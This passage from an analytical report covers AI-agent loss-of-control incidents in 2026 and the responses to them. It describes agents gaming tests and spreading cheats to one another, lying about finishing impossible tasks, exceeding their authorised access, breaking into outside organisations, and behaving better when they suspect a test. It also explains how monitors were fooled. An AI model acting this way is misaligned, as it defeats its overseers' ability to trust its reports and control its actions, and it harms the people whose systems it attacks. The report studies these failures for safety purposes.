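That is still growth, but much slower than at 4.6. A cheater's neighbours may already have seen another agent's cheat, and agents who have already cheated cannot be converted again. Warnings from the honest agents kept the share at 12 percent.

Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because the planted cheater was not the only source of cheating. About 21 of the 191 unplanted agents in each network (11 percent) cheated, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the 21 must have cheated unprompted or copied another agent that had. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty, so seeing honest work fail can also start cheating.

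On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, even with a planted cheater among them. Whether cheating spreads evidently depends heavily on the task.

Hu and colleagues derived a formula that may explain part of this. In their model, each agent sees a number of programs that passed the tests. The growth factor is that number, times the chance that an agent copies when exactly one of them is a cheat, divided by the rate at which agents pass honestly when they see no cheats. Suppose an agent sees five programs and copies a lone cheat 10 percent of the time. If agents pass honestly 80 percent of the time, the factor is

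5 × 0.10 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.6,

and the cheat dies out. If they pass honestly only 20 percent of the time, it is

5 × 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5,

and the cheat spreads. Honest programs crowd out the cheats on easy tasks, but there are few of them on hard ones. On an impossible task there are none. Impossible tasks had already led single agents to cheat in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, and this suggests that they also help cheating spread through a group.

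### What remains unknown about workplaces

Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. So the experiments can't show how often a first cheat arises among agents at work, or whether agents pick up other violations as readily, such as using a colleague's password. In an office, somebody might read an honest agent's complaint and repair the test, which would remove the reason to cheat.

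Outside an experiment, it is also hard to tell whether agents cheat because others influenced them or because they were already inclined to. OpenAI's agents shared ways to cheat before they attacked Hugging Face, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so it may have needed little persuading. Vaid's planted cheats show that influence alone can have a strong effect, though only for one mild kind of misconduct.

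Real organisations may also mix models from different developers, and a resistant model such as Claude Opus 5.5 would slow the spread. A team of copies of one susceptible model would lack that barrier. Anthropic expects that agents may interact more with one another than with people before anyone understands what makes those interactions go well.

### Circuit breakers, and where the comparison with markets fails

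A circuit breaker automatically stops a process when a measurement passes a set limit. After the flash crash, US regulators extended circuit breakers from the whole market to single shares. According to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, the SEC banned stub quotes and introduced price bands outside which a share cannot trade. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses over taxes or fees on fast trading because a pause makes traders return to the market together instead of racing one another.

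Gruetzemacher recommends similar devices for accidental loss of control over AI, from automatic off-switches in one organisation to emergency shutdowns across several countries. The smaller ones would be cheap, and people could quickly reset them after a false alarm. They have to be automatic because failures can spread quickly. If each step in the example without warnings took ten minutes, one cheat would lead to about 440 new ones in the fourth step, 40 minutes later, and a manager who checked every hour could miss all of this.

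Pausing only part of a connected system can cause new problems. On 24 August 2015, safeguards delayed the start of trading in many New York Stock Exchange shares while funds holding those shares kept trading. The funds' prices fell rapidly and set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The delays can't fully explain the disruption, because a fund tracking Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though those shares had opened on time. Still, a company could create a similar mismatch by pausing one team of agents while others kept using that team's unfinished work.

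A circuit breaker for agents would also need something to measure. In a crash the price falls in public, so an exchange knows within seconds that something is wrong. When cheating spreads, the test pass rate rises, and that is the figure a manager is most likely to watch. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. The gap between the results on visible and hidden tests could then serve as the trigger.

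Restarting is also harder. After the five-second pause in 2010, the companies behind the shares were worth as much as before, so buyers had a reason to come back. A pause leaves a cheat in the shared record, and agents will read it again when they resume. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when new agents found keys that earlier ones had left in its package store. Someone would have to clear the record before the restart, and Vaid has not yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread.

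## Early-warning tools: tests, incident counts and mandatory reports

Early-warning tools are meant to show that a failure is likely before it starts. Before July 2026, the three main kinds for AI agents were tests and risk assessments, public counts of incidents, and rules requiring developers to report incidents to a government. The tests came closest to predicting the July incidents. They had already revealed the behaviour behind them, but not how far it would go.

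### METR's assessment of agents inside AI companies

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, less than eight weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR assessed whole companies because a company can use a model internally without releasing it. Risk assessments usually cover a single model at the time of its release.

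METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Where progress is easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from a careers advice organisation, describes a test with 32 plans for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective. The best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

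Hard tasks gave agents a motive to deceive people or exceed their limits, and METR found that they routinely did so in order to finish, or to appear to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. An agent short of computing power also has a reason to take more than its share. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but the account had run out of credit, so it found a free model online and used that.

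According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR's report contains 44 incidents. METR rated them on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

To assess opportunity, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought. Rein estimated that a real model behaving this way would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

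METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Most of METR's evidence concerns agents trying to complete their assigned tasks, although 80,000 Hours goes further and describes agents pursuing goals of their own.

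The motive METR described closely matches that of the agents in OpenAI's hacking test. But METR's assessment covered February and March, before the first known signs in OpenAI's training runs, and focused on a small group of agents hiding inside a company. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and came from a test OpenAI had authorised.

METR's reassuring findings also depend on the company investigating and trying to stop the agents, and METR did not measure how hard a company would try in practice. OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious activity to its source two weeks before the break-in but let the run continue.

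### The UK study of cheating

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined a milder form of the same behaviour. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal by going out of scope or breaking an explicit rule. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, and nobody prompted them to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning and actions, and labelled any attempt to cheat. AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had identified, but the monitor can still miss attempts, so the measured rates are minimums.

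Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI infers that training methods have a large influence. OpenAI's figures for a related behaviour show no steady trend either. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for the model before it and 10 percent for the one before that.

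A flat rate of cheating can still mean growing danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each cheat in 5 percent of 1,000 runs, but 2 percent of the weaker model's attempts do damage and 20 percent of the stronger one's do. Then

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 damaging run, and 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10 damaging runs.

One case in the study came close to doing real damage. AISI had misconfigured a test so that it was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Several of the July incidents also involved an impossible task and a persistent agent with a route to the internet, but here the agent targeted its tester rather than an outside party.

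The study cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, so the study came out too late to give much warning. Knowing what percentage of runs involved any cheating also gives little idea of how bad the worst run will be.

AISI also tried two simple ways of detecting cheating. When asked afterwards, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the chain of thought also missed cases, because models often cheated without mentioning it. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

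This seems to conflict with METR's view that monitoring models' reasoning is likely to work. METR argues that the most advanced models need written reasoning for hard tasks, so a long, complicated plan should leave a trace. But a model may be able to take a single forbidden step without leaving one. In that case, monitors would be better at catching an elaborate plot than an agent that grabs a password, and most incidents so far have been closer to the second kind.

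Cheating also distorts test results, because a model that steals the answer appears more capable than it is. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, which takes time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get far less time with models before release.

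### Models that suspect a test

A test is useful as a warning only if the model would behave in much the same way outside it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance. Awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it writes this down. Invariance is the extent to which it behaves the same regardless. A highly aware model could still be safely judged by its test results if it was also invariant.

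AI models are showing more awareness that they are being tested. Anthropic looks for this awareness in its models' internal activity and counts the test transcripts in which a suspicion of being tested seems to have shaped a real choice. The share was 43 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, against 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. In AISI's earlier simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2 percent of runs.

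There is much less evidence on invariance. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. One small experiment suggests the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a planted, tempting shortcut, both with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

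| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made almost no difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. On a wider set of planted traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have flaws, and peralice had the impression that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. It may have improved more at recognising traps than at being honest. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

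Some arithmetic shows how far this could mislead a tester. Suppose that a model cheats 7 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 34 percent when it doesn't, and that it suspects one in 96 percent of test runs but only 5 percent of real jobs. The 5 percent is invented, and the other figures come from different models and tests. The rates would be

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8% in testing, and 0.05 × 7% + 0.95 × 34% ≈ 33% in use.

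The tester would report a quarter of the true rate without making any mistake in the measurement.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real companies and people in July while calling its surroundings simulated, and it might have been more careful if it had thought they were real. The effect seems to depend on the kind of test the model thinks it is in. It may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is measuring its conduct, but worse if it thinks it is in a hacking game where nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's invalid reasons for thinking a situation is simulated also make its behaviour harder to monitor.

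AISI had expected oversight to get harder. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation were likely to change. The follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch a system doing something undesirable. Many of these properties were weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. The weakening therefore also affects monitoring during real use, which might otherwise have made up for less reliable tests.

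### Why incident totals differ

In August 2026 The Guardian reported a sharp rise in AI loss-of-control incidents, based on figures from the Loss of Control Observatory. The observatory is a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with funding from AISI. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) lists more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double the June figure, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. In some, an AI system allegedly imitated its user's writing style to grant itself consent. Most of the reported incidents did no significant harm, though the researchers said a growing share showed more severe deception.

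The Observatory collects what people post publicly on X about their AI systems, often with a record of the conversation. Bollinger and colleagues rate such transcripts as one of the best public sources for detecting loss of control, high in both feasibility and value. They rate conventional incident databases as equally feasible to use but less valuable for detection. Someone from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised them on the study, so their high rating of transcripts is not fully independent.

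Other collections have very different totals. The AI Incident Database covers AI of every kind and numbers each event. The Replit agent's deletion of a customer's database is number 1152. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database covers only agents and lists 30 cases since 2022. Comparing that total with the Observatory's 300 in a month doesn't show that agents are going wrong more often, because the Observatory includes small misdeeds that a user noticed and posted about, most of which would never enter a database of established cases.

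What counts as one incident matters just as much. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor meant to give policymakers evidence about AI incidents. It groups news articles about the same story and uses AI to summarise and classify them. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry covering all of the Observatory's 300-odd incidents in July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* is also a single entry, but covers break-ins at three organisations.

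The summer's incidents could therefore add up to almost anything:

| Case | Events | Runs or agents | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 1 | about 700 agents | about 17,600 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 3, or 1 in the OECD monitor | 6 runs | not counted |
| The UK government test | 1 | 10 runs | 17 or 19, depending on the account |

Each of these units is valid for some questions. Event counts are suited to questions about victims and run counts to questions about how often a model misbehaves, but a total that mixes events and runs isn't useful for either.

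### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose the Observatory's figures are exactly right. The number of reports in a month is then

reports = agent runs × incidents per run × share of incidents that someone posts and the Observatory finds.

Only a rise in the middle term would mean that agents are behaving worse. The count could double just because people used agents twice as much, or just because users posted twice as often. It could also double if each of the three terms rose by 26 percent, since 1.26³ ≈ 2. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July may well have made people more willing to post about a misbehaving agent in the last third of the month.

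The count also doesn't show how rare incidents are, because the Observatory doesn't know how many times people ran agents. If they ran agents ten million times a day in July, 300 reports would be about one per million runs. At a hundred million times a day, it would be one per ten million. AI companies have the figures for the runs they serve.

June may also have been an unusually quiet month. If the total of 1,600 runs only to the end of July, the first six months of the year had about 1,300 reports, or about 217 a month. June had a little over 150, so comparing against it makes the jump look steeper than the trend. If the total includes most of August, June was closer to normal.

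A count is far more informative with a denominator. Anthropic could compare its rate of about one break-in per 23,500 test runs with the rate for the next model. But Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, and the rate covers only hacking tests run without the usual safeguards.

Public counts did contain a warning before July. By June the Observatory had recorded hundreds of cases of AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving users, which showed that this happened outside laboratories. But the Observatory could not track what happened inside them. On 23 June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world case they could check their methods against. By then, Claude models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and OpenAI's agents had used strangers' Hugging Face accounts without permission.

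They had also named the gap between laboratory evaluation and real-world use as the central problem, reasoning that people were watching the evaluations. But the worst incidents of the summer happened during evaluations, which nobody was monitoring closely enough.

### What developers have to report

Mandatory reports could fill that gap, since developers know things that never appear on X. Three sets of rules set deadlines for them.

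| Rules | Status in July 2026 | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, with enforcement of the underlying law starting on 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

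California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a sufficiently large AI model, whether or not they have released it. The largest of them must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. 80,000 Hours says that the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU cover models only once companies start selling them to the public, which is too strong in California's case.

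The definitions are the larger obstacle. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

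The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. There is an exception for evaluations designed to bring out this behaviour. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records, so the category might apply. But they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that the exception covers a hacking test run without safeguards. The law was intended to reveal loss of control, but it did not clearly cover the best-documented case.

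The EU code fits better, because its list of serious incidents includes cyberattacks involving a model. But it covers unreleased models less well, because the EU's AI Act governs models on the European market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so a duty to report might have depended on the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale.

All of these deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or its own model's part in it, so they can speed up reporting but not discovery. Anthropic took about seven months to find the Opus 4.6 incident, and a 15-day limit would have started only then.

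To serve as a warning, a report must also concern something that happens before the harm. None of the rules clearly covered OpenAI's alert of 27 June, because the only systems the agents were then known to have taken over were OpenAI's own. If the rules had covered it, California's deadline would have been 12 July, a day after the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The EU's five-day limit would have required a report by 2 July, nine days before the intrusion, and New York's 72-hour limit by 30 June, eleven days before it. For the report to help, the official who received it would also have had to take the alert more seriously than OpenAI's on-call staff did.

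Reports under SB 53 are also exempt from California's public records law. The state is due to publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, so for now the reports do not add to public incident counts.

### The indications-and-warning framework

There are many partial signals, so somebody has to combine them. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which adapts a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide in advance which developments would point to an attack, such as a build-up of equipment, and then watch for them.

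They call the thing to watch for an indicator and the evidence that it is happening an indication. Their indicators are all behaviours of AI systems, which makes the term narrower than an observable condition that makes an incident more likely. There are seven:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of people or of other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
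- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation
- drift, a gradual weakening of good behaviour over time

The indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
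| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by reversibility. People can still reverse the situation at Level 3 but may start to lose that ability at Level 4.

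The February paper gave no current level, describing this as outside its scope, so the framework issued no warning before July. The paper listed eleven kinds of indication, mostly from laboratory work. One was the Replit deletion, which it described as showing deception, self-preservation and scheming. The last two labels go beyond the evidence, since the agent's motives are unknown, but the incident did happen on a live system. By the paper's own criteria, the world was already at Level 2.

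On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2 on the scale, because the agents had reached real systems and every case involved acquiring resources without authorisation.

That seems low. The institute found three indicators in the UK case, which is one of the criteria for Level 4, and two in the same system would be enough for Level 3. The attempt to pass off a fake reviewer as independent also looks like strategic concealment. But Level 4 also mentions widespread incidents, and these all came from tests. People were able to stop the agents each time, so Verma's question about reversibility points to Level 3 at most. The criteria are joined by "and/or", so either reading is possible.

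On either reading, the scale stood at Level 2 on the February evidence and was still there after agents had broken into several real organisations, so it did not reflect the most important change of the year. This is partly because it uses words such as "sporadic" and "widespread" in place of rates, which nobody outside the companies can calculate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that future systems may fail in ways that no list anticipates, that these systems may already be in use at scale by the time Level 4 is reached, and that they act faster than people can respond. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued in December that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI can do.

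The August analysis identifies three conditions that all the incidents shared: developers or testers had switched off some safety classifiers, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. The second condition does not quite fit OpenAI, where a monitoring tool raised an alert during the June run. But the three conditions may be more useful than the rating, because a tester can check them before starting any agents, whereas the seven behaviours become visible only once an agent has begun to misbehave.

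## What companies and governments did after the July 2026 incidents

An early incident makes later ones less likely only if it leads someone to change something. Many people who worry about AI have hoped that a limited disaster would frighten the public and politicians, allowing measures that had seemed impossible to pass. The incidents of July 2026 partly tested that hope. OpenAI called its own case a "warning shot", and so did the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

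### Why a warning might fail

Critics of this hope, some of whom want AI development halted, point out that people have to interpret an event before they learn from it. One critic imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and lets thousands of patients die. Each hospital gives its own explanation, such as a power cut or a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the common cause, the public has lost interest.

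A near miss is even easier to dismiss, because nothing terrible happened. Observers can disagree about whether to treat it as a narrow escape or as a bug that engineers have since fixed. After industrial accidents, investigators often find earlier warnings that staff had come to accept because none had led to harm.

A frightening event can also make people want more AI. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, a government may conclude that it needs stronger AI to defend itself. Even an undeniable disaster may change little. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, yet critics say countries have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

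The usual reply is that people can improve the odds of a good response to a warning by drafting laws beforehand or deciding early what would make them stop. Others think political will is the wrong thing to hope for. Flying became safer largely because investigators worked out in detail why aircraft crashed, and engineers could learn from AI incidents in the same way even if no parliament acted.

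### OpenAI's slowdown

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It locked away the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the pause. Eight days later, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

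OpenAI gives two reasons for slowing down, the incident and the hacking ability of its next model, Astra. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. The incident probably started the pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by 30 July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Altman had already described a pause when Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, so the threat can't have started it. The technology site TechSpot points out that Sanders made the threat just over a week before OpenAI's announcement.

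OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July, it monitored only the work it considered riskiest, which did not include the hacking tests. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the runs it covers, which would give competitors that skip it a cost advantage. In training, OpenAI is expanding its use of rewards for recognising a broken task and stopping, and is building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from other agents.

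Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This may have been the most expensive decision made after the July incidents, as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had strong commercial reasons to release a new model. OpenAI had said in August that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it seems to have enforced that standard here. But outsiders cannot tell whether it would have released the same model before July.

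OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the standard in place, even though the model had attacked outsiders far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK institute's simulated exercises. OpenAI may have judged that its products' safeguards made up for this.

OpenAI also kept looking for other victims. By 30 September it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In some cases its models had got past security controls, and in others they may have disrupted an online service. The known cases by then included unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. OpenAI might never have searched for most of these cases without the Hugging Face attack.

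### What Anthropic changed, and what it had begun earlier

Anthropic paused both its own and outside partners' hacking tests of its unreleased models, and had resumed both by 31 August. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review on that date.

Anthropic now asks partners to keep unreleased models with reduced safeguards off the internet by default when testing them. Before a test, it asks the partner to have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. During the test, a monitor should read the model's reasoning and actions and, if the model leaves its permitted scope, alert a person and end the exercise.

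Some of Anthropic's other safety work began before the July incidents, so it was not a response to them. In February, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks. It also began a security programme that moved about 150 product engineers off their usual work.

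That earlier work had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic learned of this gap from the incidents, which supports the comparison with aircraft accidents. But the new rules first covered the kind of test that had just gone wrong. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing rules for the selected organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defensive security work without the usual hacking safeguards.

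### Whether development slowed

Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to the research group Epoch AI in *The Epoch Brief*. This beat the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI had found in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. OpenAI still described Astra as an upcoming model on 26 August, so at most 75 days separated its release from that of Fable 5.2. At the earlier pace, the record would have risen in that time by

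14 × 75/365 ≈ 3 points.

The score rose by five. Two models are too few to show that progress sped up, and OpenAI's precautions may have delayed Astra, which would make the gap between the two releases look unusually short. But these scores show no sign that the field as a whole slowed.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. That may well be true of individual models, but GPT-6.2 Astra appeared only about a month after the planned date for the shelved GPT-6.1. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most measures of alignment. So far, the stricter requirements seem to have blocked a worse model without producing a clearly better one.

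### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. By an early count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

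The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI development, in case the world needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said they worried that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and improve faster than people can understand or control.

They turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither competed. In an invented example, two companies get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, a company gets one more point by racing, so both race and end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

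Now suppose that a regulator takes 2 points from any company it catches racing. Racing then pays only if

2 × the chance of detection < 1,

so slowing down becomes the better choice once the regulator detects more than half of the violations. An agreement therefore needs a way to detect secret training as well as a penalty for it. The letter's phrase covers both, and neither exists today.

The letter's date is only weak evidence that it was a response to the incidents. Its text does not mention Hugging Face, and organisers would probably have needed more than a week to agree on the wording with senior staff at rival companies. Anthropic linked its support to research on self-improving AI that it had published the month before. Still, the attack may have persuaded some people to sign.

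Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger, especially where it said only that a good future is "not guaranteed". thezvi agreed that the wording was soft but thought this allowed so many senior people to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more hopeful about how people would handle AI, largely because of the letter. In 2020 he had considered a decisive warning shot improbable, defining it as an event that changed the minds of more than half of the sceptics. The signers worked in the industry and many were already worried, so their signatures can't show that most sceptics changed their minds.

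OpenAI has since promised to work on voluntary standards with other companies and to advocate international rules on when development should slow or stop. But its dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn has raised doubts about how much internal criticism it will accept. One of them had been its contact with METR and Redwood Research during the review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. The Associated Press reports that they dispute this and say they fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, outsiders may get less help in the next investigation.

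### Investigations and bills in the United States

Governments adopted much less than they proposed, and some of what they adopted was older than the incidents.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Relation to the July incidents |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on testing models before release | Adopted, voluntary | Earlier (June) |
| State investigations of OpenAI over the attack | Under way | Direct response |
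| White House safety commitments | Agreed by companies, non-binding | Later, link unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed, in a House committee | Partly a response |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Based on a draft from June |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Announced, few details | Later, link unclear |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signed, no deadlines | Later, link unclear |
| UN framework on AI risks | Proposed | Later, link unclear |

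The June order created a framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). The strongest action any US authority took against an AI model in 2026 also came before the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, because the department thought their safeguards against hacking were too weak. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

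States were the first to act after the attack. Alabama joined a multi-state letter to OpenAI in August and issued a subpoena on the 24th, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). California opened an investigation in September and issued a subpoena around the start of October. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company a year earlier, had also served a subpoena by early November. These actions are separate from an older inquiry into the safety of ChatGPT's users, which *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) described in June.

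A subpoena forces a company to hand over information, which METR and Redwood Research could not do. It is less clear whether the states can also punish OpenAI. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says developers have a legal duty to ensure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, even during testing.

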